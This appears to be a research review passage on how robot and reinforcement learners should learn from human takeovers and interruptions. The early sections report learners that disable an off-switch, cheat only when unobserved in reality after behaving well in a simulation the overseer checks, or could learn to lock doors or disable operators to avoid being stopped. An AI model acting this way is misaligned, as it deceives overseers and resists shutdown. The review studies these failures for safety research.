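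Rainbow's result depended on which move the log recorded. During an interruption, the environment replaced the agent's move to the left with a move up, into a wall. Rainbow ignored the interruption only after a code change made it learn from the move up. If it had learned from the move it proposed, it would have attributed getting stuck to moving left. In the jammed-part example, the same mistake would give the learner undeserved credit. If the learner proposes a wrong move, the overseer frees the part, and the log records the proposal, the wrong move gets a value of 0.9.

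In a second environment, an agent should not ignore changes to its actions. It can drink whisky for 5 points on the way to gold worth 50, but afterwards 90% of its moves are exploratory and mostly random. Rainbow drank the whisky, while a version with Sarsa's update learned to walk around it. Leike and colleagues did not run that version on the off-switch test. They had turned off Rainbow's usual multi-step returns because, with three-step returns, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky. With multi-step returns, the actions actually taken affect the values the agent learns, so the standard version of Rainbow might not have ignored the off switch either.

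### Ignoring, avoiding and deceiving the overseer

Leike and colleagues attributed the contrast to off-policy and on-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt showed that this explanation fails. Their model is the modified-action Markov decision process, in which the function P_A that determines the executed action can depend on the learner's entire policy as well as the current state. P_A can therefore represent an overseer who inspects the policy before letting the learner act.

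An algorithm's incentives depend on the equation it solves in the long run. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, which uses the same update as Safe Sarsa, both converge to the best policy for a world without modifications, even though Virtual Sarsa is on-policy. Empirical Sarsa, which is plain Sarsa, accounts for modifications at later steps but not at the present one, so it has an incentive to steer towards states with less oversight but not to disguise its current action. Its equations sometimes have no solution. Evolution strategies, which try variants of a whole policy and keep those that get the most reward, have an incentive to do both.

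The algorithms behave differently in a small test environment. The agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts for real, an overseer simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the overseer aborts the real task, with a penalty of 3. The table adds an honest policy for comparison, and the last column follows from these rewards.

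| Algorithm | Task chosen | Action in simulation | Action attempted in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit, then aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit, then aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| Honest policy | Real | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. Evolution strategies behaved well in the simulation and cheated in reality, although it was never instructed to deceive anyone. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite receiving the least reward, because their constant failures make the flaw in the reward obvious to the overseer.

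On versions of the off-switch and whisky tests, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. No algorithm got both right, because each one either accounts for modified actions in both tests or ignores them in both. Engineers can get both right by choosing which action to log in each case. If the log records the executed action, Q-learning ignores the modification. If it records the proposed action, Q-learning takes the modification into account as part of how the world responds. That works only when the modification depends on the proposed action and the state, not on the rest of the policy.

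### What the theorems leave out

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a table with a separate entry for every state-action pair, and infinitely many visits to each pair. Langlois and Everitt note that taking occasional random actions, the usual remedy, does not guarantee those visits because the overseer may override the random actions too. With finite data, values that the learner has rarely tested can stay wrong throughout training.

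Neural networks add another problem, because a change to one state's value also changes the values of similar states. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the definition to several agents learning at once, warns that a network may overfit to the states that interruptions push the agent into. It suggests training more often on data from agents that nobody has interrupted for a long time. This could reduce overfitting, but in a task like the jammed-part example it would also remove much of the data on what happens after a jam.

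Interruptions affect a policy with memory even after training ends. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) studies such policies for drones and treats the modified-action process as the closest existing formal model. After a handback, the drone's memory may contain a stretch of flight that its own policy would never have produced. Safe Sarsa changes what the critic learns from that stretch, but it does not change the memory the policy must now act from.

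The theorem about Q-learning covers interruptions that replace the learner's actions while the task continues. A shutdown that ends the episode is different because it removes the rewards that would have followed from the learning target, and the learned values reflect that loss. *Enter the Matrix* (2017), which also uses Q-learning, points out that an agent can learn to avoid being stopped without knowing that a stop button exists. It can try locking a door or disabling the operator and find that the trial lasts longer and yields more reward.

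Orseau and Armstrong prove that even an idealised planning agent, which no computer could run, can meet the weaker version of their definition in every deterministic, computable environment. They offer this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would necessarily resist being shut down. But their proof treats the interruption as separate from the environment that the agent models when it plans.

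*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) lets agents in its environment choose to shut themselves down for zero reward or tamper with their reward to make it permanently higher. Some catastrophic states also carry a positive reward. The paper proves that in such settings, no single reward function can guarantee that an agent maximising it meets all five standard criteria for corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown. The two results are compatible because unbiased learning from interruptions does not stop an agent from choosing to tamper with its reward when it can gain by doing so.

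*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that a sufficiently capable agent may resist or circumvent shutdown. It asks developers to build override mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning loop and that the agent can't tamper with, rather than relying on the learning algorithm to keep the agent interruptible. Such a mechanism can work even if the learner has an incentive to avoid being overridden, but it does not remove that incentive.

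### When the person's command is part of the observation

A learner that ignores the overseer is well suited to working alone later, but some machines will always work with a person. Someone steering a prosthetic arm, for example, knows which cup they want, and the arm can find out only from their commands. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained an assistant, or copilot, on both the user's commands and the sensor readings. The critic estimates the value of each action given the state and the user's goal.

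This design never divides credit. The critic credits the executed action with the return that followed and treats the user as part of the environment. It would value the sloppy grasp at 0.81, which is correct for a machine that always has a user. The design also handles the loose and tight jams of the earlier example, because the overseer's command indicates which kind the copilot faces.

The copilot does not simply take the action with the highest value, because users who see their commands ignored lose the feedback they need to steer. Reddy and colleagues first subtract the lowest action value in the state from all the others, giving Q′. An action is acceptable if

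Q′(s, a) ≥ (1 − α) Q′(s, a*),

where a* is the best action and s includes the user's command. The copilot then executes the acceptable action most similar to the command. Suppose three actions have values of 10, 7 and 2, which become 8, 5 and 0. With α = 0.6 the threshold is 3.2, so the user may have the second action but not the third. With α = 0.3 the threshold is 5.6 and only the best action remains. At α = 1 the user's command always goes through.

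The reward combines general terms that engineers write in advance, such as a penalty for tilting, with a signal for success or failure at the user's goal. Reddy and colleagues tested the method on the game Lunar Lander, in which the copilot could not see the landing site. When a simulated pilot with slow reactions flew with the copilot instead of alone, its rate of successful landings rose from 15% to 29% of episodes and its crash rate fell from 75% to 19%. The copilot alone succeeded in under 3% of episodes.

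Twelve people then flew 30 episodes with help and 30 without, at α = 0.6. All of them had significantly more successes and fewer crashes with the copilot. People and copilot together succeeded more often than the copilot alone, but also crashed more often. Some users found the copilot somewhat inconsistent and too aggressive in stabilising the craft.

Four people also landed a real quadrotor with its camera pointing at a chosen object. The results were similar, though Reddy and colleagues call the evidence mainly anecdotal. α was 1 while the user pressed a key and 0 otherwise, so control switched between the user and the copilot instead of being blended. Users tended to turn the camera towards the object first and then leave the flying to the copilot.

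With undivided credit, a copilot becomes dependent on the partner it trained with. One simulated pilot only signalled the direction of the landing site and never fired the main engine. That pilot succeeded in 46% of episodes with a copilot trained for it, but in none with a copilot trained for a slow-reacting pilot.

### Shared control since 2025

UCLA's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a system that reads brain signals from outside the skull and uses an AI copilot to help move a cursor or a robotic arm. According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the copilot raised the rate of reaching cursor targets 2.1-fold for healthy participants and 3.9-fold for a paralysed one. The paralysed participant used the arm to move blocks at a 93% success rate with the copilot and could not complete the task without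 it. There is no useful way to divide the credit for this participant's success, since neither the person's signals nor the copilot would have been enough alone.

Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, train a copilot that adds a small correction to each human command. Training with a real person for long enough would be impractical, so they built a stand-in that replays human commands from less than five minutes of recordings. Sixteen people tried the copilot on gears, pegs and nuts, and it raised success by up to 30% on nut threading. Demonstrations recorded with the copilot were also better training data for robot policies. When the number of successful demonstrations was equal, a policy trained on assisted ones inserted the gear in 9 of 20 attempts, compared with none for a policy trained on unassisted ones.

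Sha and colleagues also tested an older approach, which steers a policy trained on expert data towards the user's commands. In simulated nut threading, this lowered an expert pilot's progress score from 0.61 to 0.28, which shows that a competent pilot and a competent policy can still interfere with each other. Their own method has a related limitation. Its stand-in is based on the assumption that people behave the same way with the copilot as without it, but real users adapt.

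Users may want more than task success. *SAPS* (2026), which blends human commands with a pretrained robot policy, cites a study of 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, in which some preferred keeping control to performing better. Training a copilot only on task success would not penalize it for taking control from these users.

Blending can also help train a robot that will later work alone. In the usual method, HG-DAgger, a person takes over completely to correct the robot, which then learns to imitate the corrections. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead executes a weighted average of the person's command and the policy's. The policy's share grows when the two commands point the same way and the policy is confident, and shrinks as the person pushes harder. Under the paper's formula, when the person pushes at a fifth of full strength in the same direction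 as a fully confident policy, the policy's share is about 91%. A full push in the opposite direction soon gives the person almost complete control.

After five rounds of training with blending, the robot stowed a can in a cupboard in 70% of trials, compared with 40% for HG-DAgger, and scooped almonds in 50%, compared with 15%. Each percentage comes from 20 trials, and two of the paper's authors supplied the corrections. With corrections from 14 novices, the gains were smaller, but on the almond task the success rate fell to zero with HG-DAgger and still rose with blending.

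When commands are blended, the control-source label has no clear value. During the experts' interventions, the policy supplied half of the command on average. *BlenDAgger* avoids having to assign each step to one party by training the robot to imitate the blended command. Smith and colleagues also tested a version that executed the blend but trained only on the person's part. In a simulated coffee-making task, this version succeeded 23% of the time after three rounds, compared with 27% for the full method and 5% for HG-DAgger. The four-point gap between the two blending versions is about as large as the variation between training runs, so most of the gain over HG-DAgger seems to come from sharing control during data collection, and much less from which command the robot imitates.

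## Takeovers as penalties or bonuses: RLIF, driving copilots and Q-OIL

An overseer who takes over has judged that something was going wrong, but a critic trained only on the task's final reward doesn't use that judgement. Engineers can use the takeover itself as a reward signal, either by penalising the learner's behaviour before it or by giving a bonus for the overseer's actions after it.

### A penalty for the last action

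In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained robots on takeovers alone, reasoning that people can often spot a mistake more easily than they can correct it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision gives the car little worth copying, since a good driver would have avoided the situation. But the braking is good evidence that the car was driving badly.

RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) works in rounds. During an episode, the overseer can take over at any step, act for a while and hand back control. The learner's last action before each takeover gets a reward of −1. Every other step, including the overseer's own, gets 0, and there is no reward for completing the task. All the steps go into one dataset, and an ordinary off-policy algorithm trains the critic and the policy on it. The learner then starts the next round with its new policy.

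In the running example, the sloppy grasp gets −1, while the freeing move and the insertion get 0. A careful grasp leads to no takeover, so its value is 0. The two grasps now differ in value by 1, compared with 0.09 for a critic that credits the sloppy grasp with the rescue. Bootstrapping also passes the penalty back to earlier actions. If the robot had approached the part at an angle that always led to a sloppy grasp, the approach would have a value of −0.9. The penalty doesn't depend on how long the overseer works after taking over, so the learner gets the same penalty for a jam that takes a minute to clear as for one that takes a second.

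### The overseer's judgement and the overseer's skill

RLIF depends on takeovers tending to follow bad actions. Luo and colleagues model this with a value function Q_ref, which represents the overseer's judgement of each action:

P(takeover in state s) = β if Q_ref(s, overseer's action) > Q_ref(s, learner's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

Here δ is the loss that the overseer tolerates, and β is how reliably they act on their judgement. Most of the experiments set β to about 0.95. The learner can outperform the overseer because the overseer's judgement can be much better than their control of the robot.

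Write V* for the return of the best policy, V_exp for the return of the overseer's own policy and V_ref for the return of the policy behind their judgement. Luo and colleagues derive an upper bound on how far the trained policy falls short of V*, and a matching one for DAgger, the standard method of imitating an expert's actions in the states that the learner visits:

RLIF: min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ)

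DAgger: (V* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ)

For DAgger, ε is the share of visited states in which the trained policy picks a different action from the overseer's policy. For RLIF, ε is the larger of that share and the share in which the trained policy differs from the reference policy. If V* is 0.9, V_ref is 0.85 and V_exp is 0.6, with δ = 0.05, ε = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, the last term is 0.15, and the bound is 0.20 for RLIF and 0.45 for DAgger.

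The paper concludes that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. This is too strong, because ε may differ between the two methods, and a smaller upper bound on a loss does not guarantee a smaller loss. The bounds do show how RLIF could have an advantage, since DAgger is limited by what the overseer can do, while RLIF is limited by the better of what they can do and what they can recognise.

The experiments fit this account. In one simulated task, a robot hand had to rotate a pen to a target position. The table gives success rates in per cent for simulated overseers of three skill levels.

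| Overseer's skill, relative to a near-optimal expert | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 |
| About 40% | 80.9 | 34.1 | 60.0 |
| About 10% | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 77.8 | 35.1 | 54.0 |

RLIF's advantage over HG-DAgger, which imitates the corrections, was largest with the least skilled overseer, but that overseer still had excellent judgement because Q_ref came from a strong policy. Luo and colleagues varied skill and judgement separately on a simulated walking robot. An overseer with about 20% skill and good judgement trained the robot to a score of 102.9, where 100 is the reference expert's score. An overseer with 110% skill but the judgement of a 10% policy trained it to only 78.9 on average, and the results varied widely between runs.

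When takeovers are random, the learner cannot infer from their timing which actions were bad. Even so, RLIF with random takeovers scored 106.5 on the walking task when the overseer was highly skilled, and 19.1 when the overseer was poor. This is probably because the overseer's own steps are seldom penalised, so the critic learns to value those steps highly whenever the takeovers occur. Part of RLIF's success may therefore come from indirectly imitating the overseer.

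A person also supervised a real robot arm and took control by touching a 3D mouse. Using camera images, the arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and it succeeded in all 20 test trials after six rounds, or about 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95% success rate after seven rounds. Each episode lasted at most five seconds, or 50 steps, so a penalty always came soon after the mistake that caused it.

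### Charging for the angle between two actions

Driving offers less control over that delay. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022), a person supervised a simulated car with their hands on a steering wheel. The paper's method, HACO, also uses no task reward. At each step of an intervention, it raises the value of the person's action and lowers the value of the action the car had proposed. It then propagates these values to earlier steps by bootstrapping.

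Without a penalty for takeovers, this teaches the car to seek them. The highest values are in states where the person has demonstrated what to do, and bootstrapping passes them back to the states just before. Steering towards the edge of the road becomes valuable because a takeover usually follows. When Li and colleagues removed the penalty, the trained car drove straight at the boundary and completed none of the test routes. The critic had estimated the value of the car and its overseer acting together, but the car was tested without an overseer.

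The charge depends on the angle between the car's proposed action and the person's, treating each combination of steering and acceleration as an arrow:

C = 1 − cos(angle between the two actions)

The penalty is 0 if the arrows point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. HACO applies it only at the first step of a takeover, because that is the action the person chose to override. A second critic estimates the sum of future penalties, and the policy maximises the first critic's estimate minus the second's, plus a small bonus for varied actions.

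In the jammed-part example, HACO therefore penalises the move that the learner proposes once the part has jammed, whereas RLIF penalises the grasp that led to the takeover. If every wrong move points directly away from the freeing move, HACO's expected penalty in the jammed state is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and bootstrapping passes 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 of it to the sloppy grasp. The penalty shrinks as the learner learns to propose the right move, even if the overseer keeps taking over at every jam. It measures disagreement with the overseer, which is not quite the same as the need for help. It also ignores the size of an action, so a learner that brakes gently where the person brakes hard receives no penalty if neither is steering.

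The angle-based charge does help when a person reacts late. Suppose the car swerves and is already steering back when the driver grabs the wheel. A fixed charge of 1 would punish the car for steering back, but the angle-based charge is close to 0 because the car and driver are steering the same way. In the tests, the car trained with a fixed charge never left its starting point, which Li and colleagues attribute to such mistimed takeovers.

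After 30,000 training steps, which took about 50 minutes, the full HACO method completed 83% of unseen test routes without an overseer. The person drove for 28% of the training steps. A reinforcement learning agent with a hand-written reward needed a million steps to reach 82% and had about 2,770 safety violations during training, compared with 30 for HACO. HACO completed only 40% of the routes when the person took over less often and for longer. The trained cars also drove slowly and yielded often, probably because people usually slow a car down to rescue it.

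*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) keeps the same first-step penalty and adds one for actions likely to disturb the traffic behind. A traffic model predicts how the following cars will respond, and the new penalty applies when the car's acceleration first crosses a threshold. This gives the learner feedback on steps where nobody intervenes. Late in training, the car disturbed traffic about half as often as HACO's. The person drove for about 7,800 steps, compared with 8,400 for HACO. The success rate was 85%, against 83% for HACO, a difference within the variation between runs.

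Huang and colleagues also repeated the two failed variants. The car again stayed still with a fixed penalty and headed for the boundary with no penalty, completing 2% of the routes in each case. Both papers ran these variants only once, with one driver each, so the exact figures mean little, but the failures were extreme and took the same form in both papers.

### A lander that never lands

A parked car gives its overseer little reason to take over, so a car trained to avoid takeovers may learn not to drive. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) argue that this is a general weakness of training a learner to avoid takeovers. In one of their experiments, a simulated overseer stopped a lunar lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid being stopped by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

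Their argument describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. This is its occupancy measure:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s and a_t = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the numbers add up to 1. A list of these numbers, one for each state and action, is a point in a space of many dimensions. If the learner may choose its actions at random with any probabilities, the points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. The takeover rate is a weighted sum of the coordinates,

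I(d) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a),

where φ(s, a) is the probability that the overseer intervenes when the learner takes action a in state s. A weighted sum always reaches its minimum on a face of the polytope, which may be a single corner or something much larger. Every policy on that face avoids takeovers equally well.

In the running example, the face is large when the overseer intervenes only on sloppy grasps. Two robots might both grasp carefully. One inserts the part, so its occupancy is 0.1 for the grasp and 0.09 for the insertion, with the rest on the time after the task ends. The other holds the part forever, so its occupancy is 0.1 for the grasp and 0.9 for waiting. Neither causes a takeover, so both are on the face, but the first has a return of 0.9 and the second a return of 0. Pronovost and colleagues call the overseer informative if the policies on the face differ little in their true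 return. An overseer who stops every action that differs from the best one reduces the face to a single point.

RLIF's own model of the overseer can fall short of this. Waiting one step before the insertion lowers the return by 0.1, from 1 to 0.9. An overseer with δ = 0.05 would object to the first wait. An overseer with δ = 0.2 would never object, because no single wait lowers the return enough, even though waiting forever loses the whole return. RLIF's bound allows for this failure, since its last term grows to 2ε, which is too large for a useful guarantee.

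A falling number of takeovers is therefore weak evidence that a robot is improving. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that fewer interventions may not mean improvement if failures increase.

### Staying close to an earlier policy

Something else has to select a policy from the face. RLIF's underlying algorithm rewards randomness to encourage exploration. Pronovost and colleagues show that, when this reward is small, RLIF in effect optimises a task reward of zero among the policies that avoid takeovers, with only the preference for randomness to choose between them. Their alternative, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning or RIFT, uses an earlier policy π_0, such as one trained on demonstrations. It maximises the expected value of

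Σ_t γ^t [ −φ(s_t, a_t) − ω KL(π(s_t) ‖ π_0(s_t)) ]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones, and ω sets the weight of the KL term. In the running example, suppose the earlier policy usually grasps sloppily but nearly always inserts a freed part. The takeover penalty moves RIFT towards the careful grasp. No takeover happens at the insertion, so the KL term keeps that behaviour unchanged.

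Pronovost and colleagues prove that the best policy under this kind of objective causes fewer takeovers than π_0, unless π_0 already causes as few as possible. The guarantee does not cover task success, which depends on what π_0 contributes. They also prove that when a face has more than one point, no rule for choosing among the points is best for every task reward. To illustrate this, they built an earlier policy from takeover penalties alone. It succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed its success rate.

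RIFT did much better than RLIF with a more useful earlier policy. In the lunar lander experiments with overseers who compare action values, RIFT landed successfully 99% of the time and RLIF 62%. Delaying each stop by 32 steps left RIFT at 99% but reduced RLIF to 1%. RIFT also reached 95% when the overseer missed 99% of the steps that should have caused a stop. False alarms did more damage because they cut episodes short. When 99% of otherwise good episodes contained one, RIFT's success rate fell to 61%, about the same as RLIF's.

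These experiments favour RIFT in one respect. The overseer can only stop the episode, whereas in the original RLIF experiments the overseer also took actions that became training data. RLIF's collapse under delay therefore shows how the penalty performs without any demonstrations to compensate for it. All the overseers were also simulated.

How the software records a stop also matters. If it treats the stop as the end of the task, the critic's target is −1, with nothing added for future rewards, whereas if it treats the stop as a break in the recording, the target is −1 + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state. When Pronovost and colleagues tried the first option with the penalty set to zero, the policy still learned to avoid stops and its success rate collapsed, because ending the episode was itself a penalty. They therefore recommend the second option, which leaves the explicit penalty as the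 only penalty for a stop.

### What eight overseers did

*Q-OIL* tested whether real takeovers follow single bad actions. Eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three manipulation tasks. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 episodes and 200,000 steps. The researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to judge what the robot and the people had done.

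People tended to take over when the state's value had levelled off or fallen. The change in value over the last k steps, V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}), was lower before takeovers than at other times for every participant and task. The value of the robot's action divided by the value of the best available action was nearly the same at takeovers as at other times, which suggests that people were not reacting to single bad actions.

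The researchers turned this into a model that predicts a takeover when progress over the last nine steps falls below a threshold. On held-out data, it identified 61% of the steps where people intervened, compared with 45% for a rule based on the latest action. Its takeover predictions were correct 17.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for that rule and 8.4% for random guessing. Progress therefore predicts takeovers better than the latest action does, but most of the variation in their timing remains unexplained. The fitted threshold was negative, so the model responds more to a clear fall in value than to a pause.

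This finding partly answers the objection about the lander. An overseer who reacts to a lack of progress would probably take over from a lander that hovered indefinitely, or from a robot that held a part without inserting it. Real overseers may therefore be more informative than one who guards only against crashes, but their takeovers are weaker evidence of which action was at fault.

The corrections were often poor, and 83% of the intervention segments fell short of the reference policy's pace. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. A method that always ranks the person's action above the robot's, as HACO does, would have been wrong in at least 30% of these corrections.

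### A bonus that stays on the overseer's steps

*Q-OIL* treats a correction as a suggestion about where to explore. Each step of an intervention receives a small bonus b on top of the task reward, and the learner's own steps receive no bonus. The bonus makes the policy more likely to try what the overseer did, while the task reward eventually determines whether those actions were good.

With a single critic, this would reward the learner for getting into trouble. Suppose b = 0.1 and the learner has started to copy the freeing move. That move is then worth 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0, and bootstrapping gives the sloppy grasp a value of 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9, the same as the careful grasp. If b were any larger, the learner would do better by jamming the part on purpose.

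*Q-OIL* therefore trains two critics. The task critic never receives the bonus:

Q_task(s, a) ← r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

The optimistic critic adds the bonus for the current step but takes its estimate of the future from the task critic:

Q_opt(s, a) ← r + bonus + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

The policy then shifts towards actions with a high Q_opt, and a weaker term pulls it directly towards the corrections. In the example, Q_opt is 1.0 for the freeing move and 0.81 for the sloppy grasp. The bonus stays on the overseer's step, and the careful grasp is still valued 0.09 higher than the sloppy one. The average bonus for the freeing move shrinks as the learner frees more jams by itself, because it gets no bonus for doing so.

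The second critic blocks only the bonus. The overseer's success can still inflate the task critic's own estimate for the sloppy grasp.

In a small grid world, a single critic spread the bonus to every state the learner had visited, and the resulting policy got stuck before reaching its goal. On simulated robot tasks, the two-critic version was stable for bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5, while the single-critic version failed at the high end of that range.

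Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs in total. *Q-OIL* had the highest success rates and needed fewer interventions than the other methods. RLIF did not learn either task within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. It had succeeded at inserting a peg and unfolding a cloth, but those tasks had different supervisors and took at most 50 steps. One of the simulated tasks took around 400 steps, and in a longer task a penalty can fall further from the mistake.

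On three real tasks with a single arm, *Q-OIL* reached success rates 10% to 50% higher than the methods it was compared with, and needed almost 30% less human effort. The researchers also used it to improve a large pretrained policy for two-armed robots. The comparison method combined reinforcement learning with imitation of the corrections, as *Q-OIL* does, but without the bonus. With *Q-OIL*, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, compared with none for the other method. It succeeded in pouring coffee beans from a test tube in seven of ten attempts, compared with three for the other method.

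One person supervised training on the single-arm tasks, and the two-armed results also come from very few training runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The advantage also depends on how good the overseer's help is. With simulated overseers who never failed, most of the methods learned quickly and imitation was competitive.

### Which actions should carry the penalty

If people take over after a spell of poor progress, the last action before the takeover may be no worse than the eight before it. Bootstrapping passes the penalty back to earlier actions, so putting all of it on the last one is less arbitrary than it looks. If the learner's policy reliably leads from an action to a takeover nine steps later, 91% of the penalty reaches that action with γ = 0.99, the value Luo and colleagues used on their robot, and 39% with γ = 0.9.

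Bootstrapping can't assign blame correctly when the penalty depends on history that is missing from the critic's input. Suppose the robot reaches the same position twice, once after steady progress and once after fumbling for nine steps, and makes the same sensible move each time. The overseer takes over only after the fumbling. If the two cases are equally common, a critic that receives only the current position gives the move an average penalty of 0.5, so a sensible move gets part of the blame for the fumbling. Adding recent history to the critic's input would let it distinguish the two cases, but it would then need more data.

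*Res-HIL* (2026) penalises several of the learner's steps before each takeover, the last one most heavily and earlier ones progressively less, because it is less certain that those contributed. It counts only the first few interventions in an episode, so that a run of takeovers can't outweigh the reward for finishing the task. Spreading the penalty suits overseers who respond to a stall, but a fixed window also penalises good actions when the trouble began after the window's start.

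*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) keeps the takeover signal out of the critic. It trains a model to predict how likely a takeover is and uses the prediction only when updating the policy. The critic still learns from the task reward, so errors in the takeover model can't spread to earlier steps through the critic's estimates, but neither can correct predictions. If a sloppy grasp causes a takeover many steps later, this method discourages the grasp only if the model can already predict the takeover when the grasp happens.

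## HIL-SERL: human and robot experience in one replay buffer

RLIF, HACO and *Q-OIL* change the reward when a person takes over. Older methods used no reward and trained the learner to copy people. In the simplest version, engineers record demonstrations and train the learner to pick the demonstrated action in each recorded state. The recordings cover only the states that a competent person reaches, so the learner has no guidance once a mistake takes it outside them.

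Suppose the learner slips with probability ε at each step and then stays off course until the episode ends. Over T steps, the expected number of steps off course is

Σ_{t=1}^{T} [1 − (1 − ε)^t] ≈ εT²/2

as long as εT is small. With ε = 0.001, this is about 5 steps in an episode of 100 and 19 in an episode of 200. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss, because a longer episode has more chances for a first slip and more steps left to spoil afterwards.

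Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger in 2011 to deal with this. The learner acts, an expert records the action they would have taken in each state it reached, and the learner retrains on all the actions recorded so far. The error rate now applies to the learner's own states, including the off-course ones, so an episode contains about εT mistakes. If each takes one step to correct, the loss is 0.1 steps in an episode of 100 and 0.2 in an episode of 200. This linear growth depends on mistakes being quick to undo, and a robot that knocks the part off the table still loses the rest of the episode.

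HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues introduced later in the decade, uses only the corrections that a person makes after deciding to take over. In the running example, a DAgger expert would label the starting state with a careful grasp, whereas an HG-DAgger overseer acts only after the jam. The learner therefore gets data on how to free the part but not on how to avoid jamming it. Neither method assigns credit to outcomes, because the loss measures only the distance between the learner's action and the person's and would be the same if every episode had failed.

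### Two buffers and one update rule

HIL-SERL collects corrections much as HG-DAgger does but uses them for reinforcement learning. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with two replay buffers, which store past steps for training. The demonstration buffer starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the RL buffer collects steps taken during training. The overseer's steps go into both buffers, while the learner's own steps go only into the RL buffer.

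Each training batch takes half its steps from each buffer, which gives human steps extra weight. If the demonstration buffer held 4,000 steps and the RL buffer 32,000, training would draw each intervention step nine times as often as each of the learner's own steps.

The critic's loss has the same form for every step:

L = E[(Q(s, a) − r − γ Q̄(s′, a′))²], with a′ drawn from the learner's policy

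Here a is the executed action, whether the human or the policy chose it, and Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. The policy update favours actions with high values and adds a small bonus for randomness. The buffers preserve much of the information that a control-source label would record, but the update uses it only through the extra sampling.

The reward comes from an image classifier, which gives 1 when the task looks complete and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained one for each task on about 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples, which took roughly five minutes to collect. Accuracy was generally above 95%. The reward depends only on the scene, so a success that the person completes earns the same reward as one that the robot completes.

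The critic bootstraps on the learner's own next action, so the sloppy grasp's value depends on an estimate for moves that the overseer never lets the learner make. Even once the learner can free the part itself and the sloppy grasp is worth the optimal 0.81, discounting favours the careful grasp, and by more than in the running example. The robots acted ten times a second, mostly with γ at 0.97 or 0.98. At 0.97, a jam that delays success by one second lowers the return by 26%.

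### Results against HG-DAgger

The tasks included inserting a memory card, assembling a shelf, fitting a timing belt with two arms and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. HIL-SERL succeeded in every trial, with ten trials for the complete shelf and 100 for each of the other tasks. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours per task, except for the timing belt, which took six.

Luo, Xu and colleagues gave HG-DAgger the same number of episodes as HIL-SERL and aimed for a comparable number of interventions. Its success rate was 95% at clipping a cable, 29% at inserting the memory card and 2% at fitting the timing belt. Its reported average of 49.7% includes Jenga and flipping an object in a pan, where the comparison policy only copied demonstrations. Without those two tasks, the average is 54%. HIL-SERL was also faster, at 5.4 seconds per task against 9.6.

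With HIL-SERL, the share of steps under human control fell to zero during training, and individual interventions grew shorter. With HG-DAgger, the share did not fall consistently. The success rates rule out the possibility that the HIL-SERL robot avoided takeovers by doing nothing.

Corrections mattered a great deal on some tasks. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the robot succeeded 48% of the time on the memory card task and never on the car dashboard task, though it still reached 100% on the pan task.

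Luo, Xu and colleagues attribute the robot's reliability to the learner trying out its own policy and learning from both success and failure, and to dynamic programming, which here means passing values back from state to state by bootstrapping. They do not treat credit for a rescued episode as a separate problem. In the memory-card task, the robot's paths narrowed into a funnel leading to the slot, where small changes to an action came to make a large difference to its estimated value. This is good evidence that the critic learned which actions matter near the slot, but it doesn't test whether the critic gave the right value to the mistakes that people rescued the robot from.

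### Long interventions that end in success

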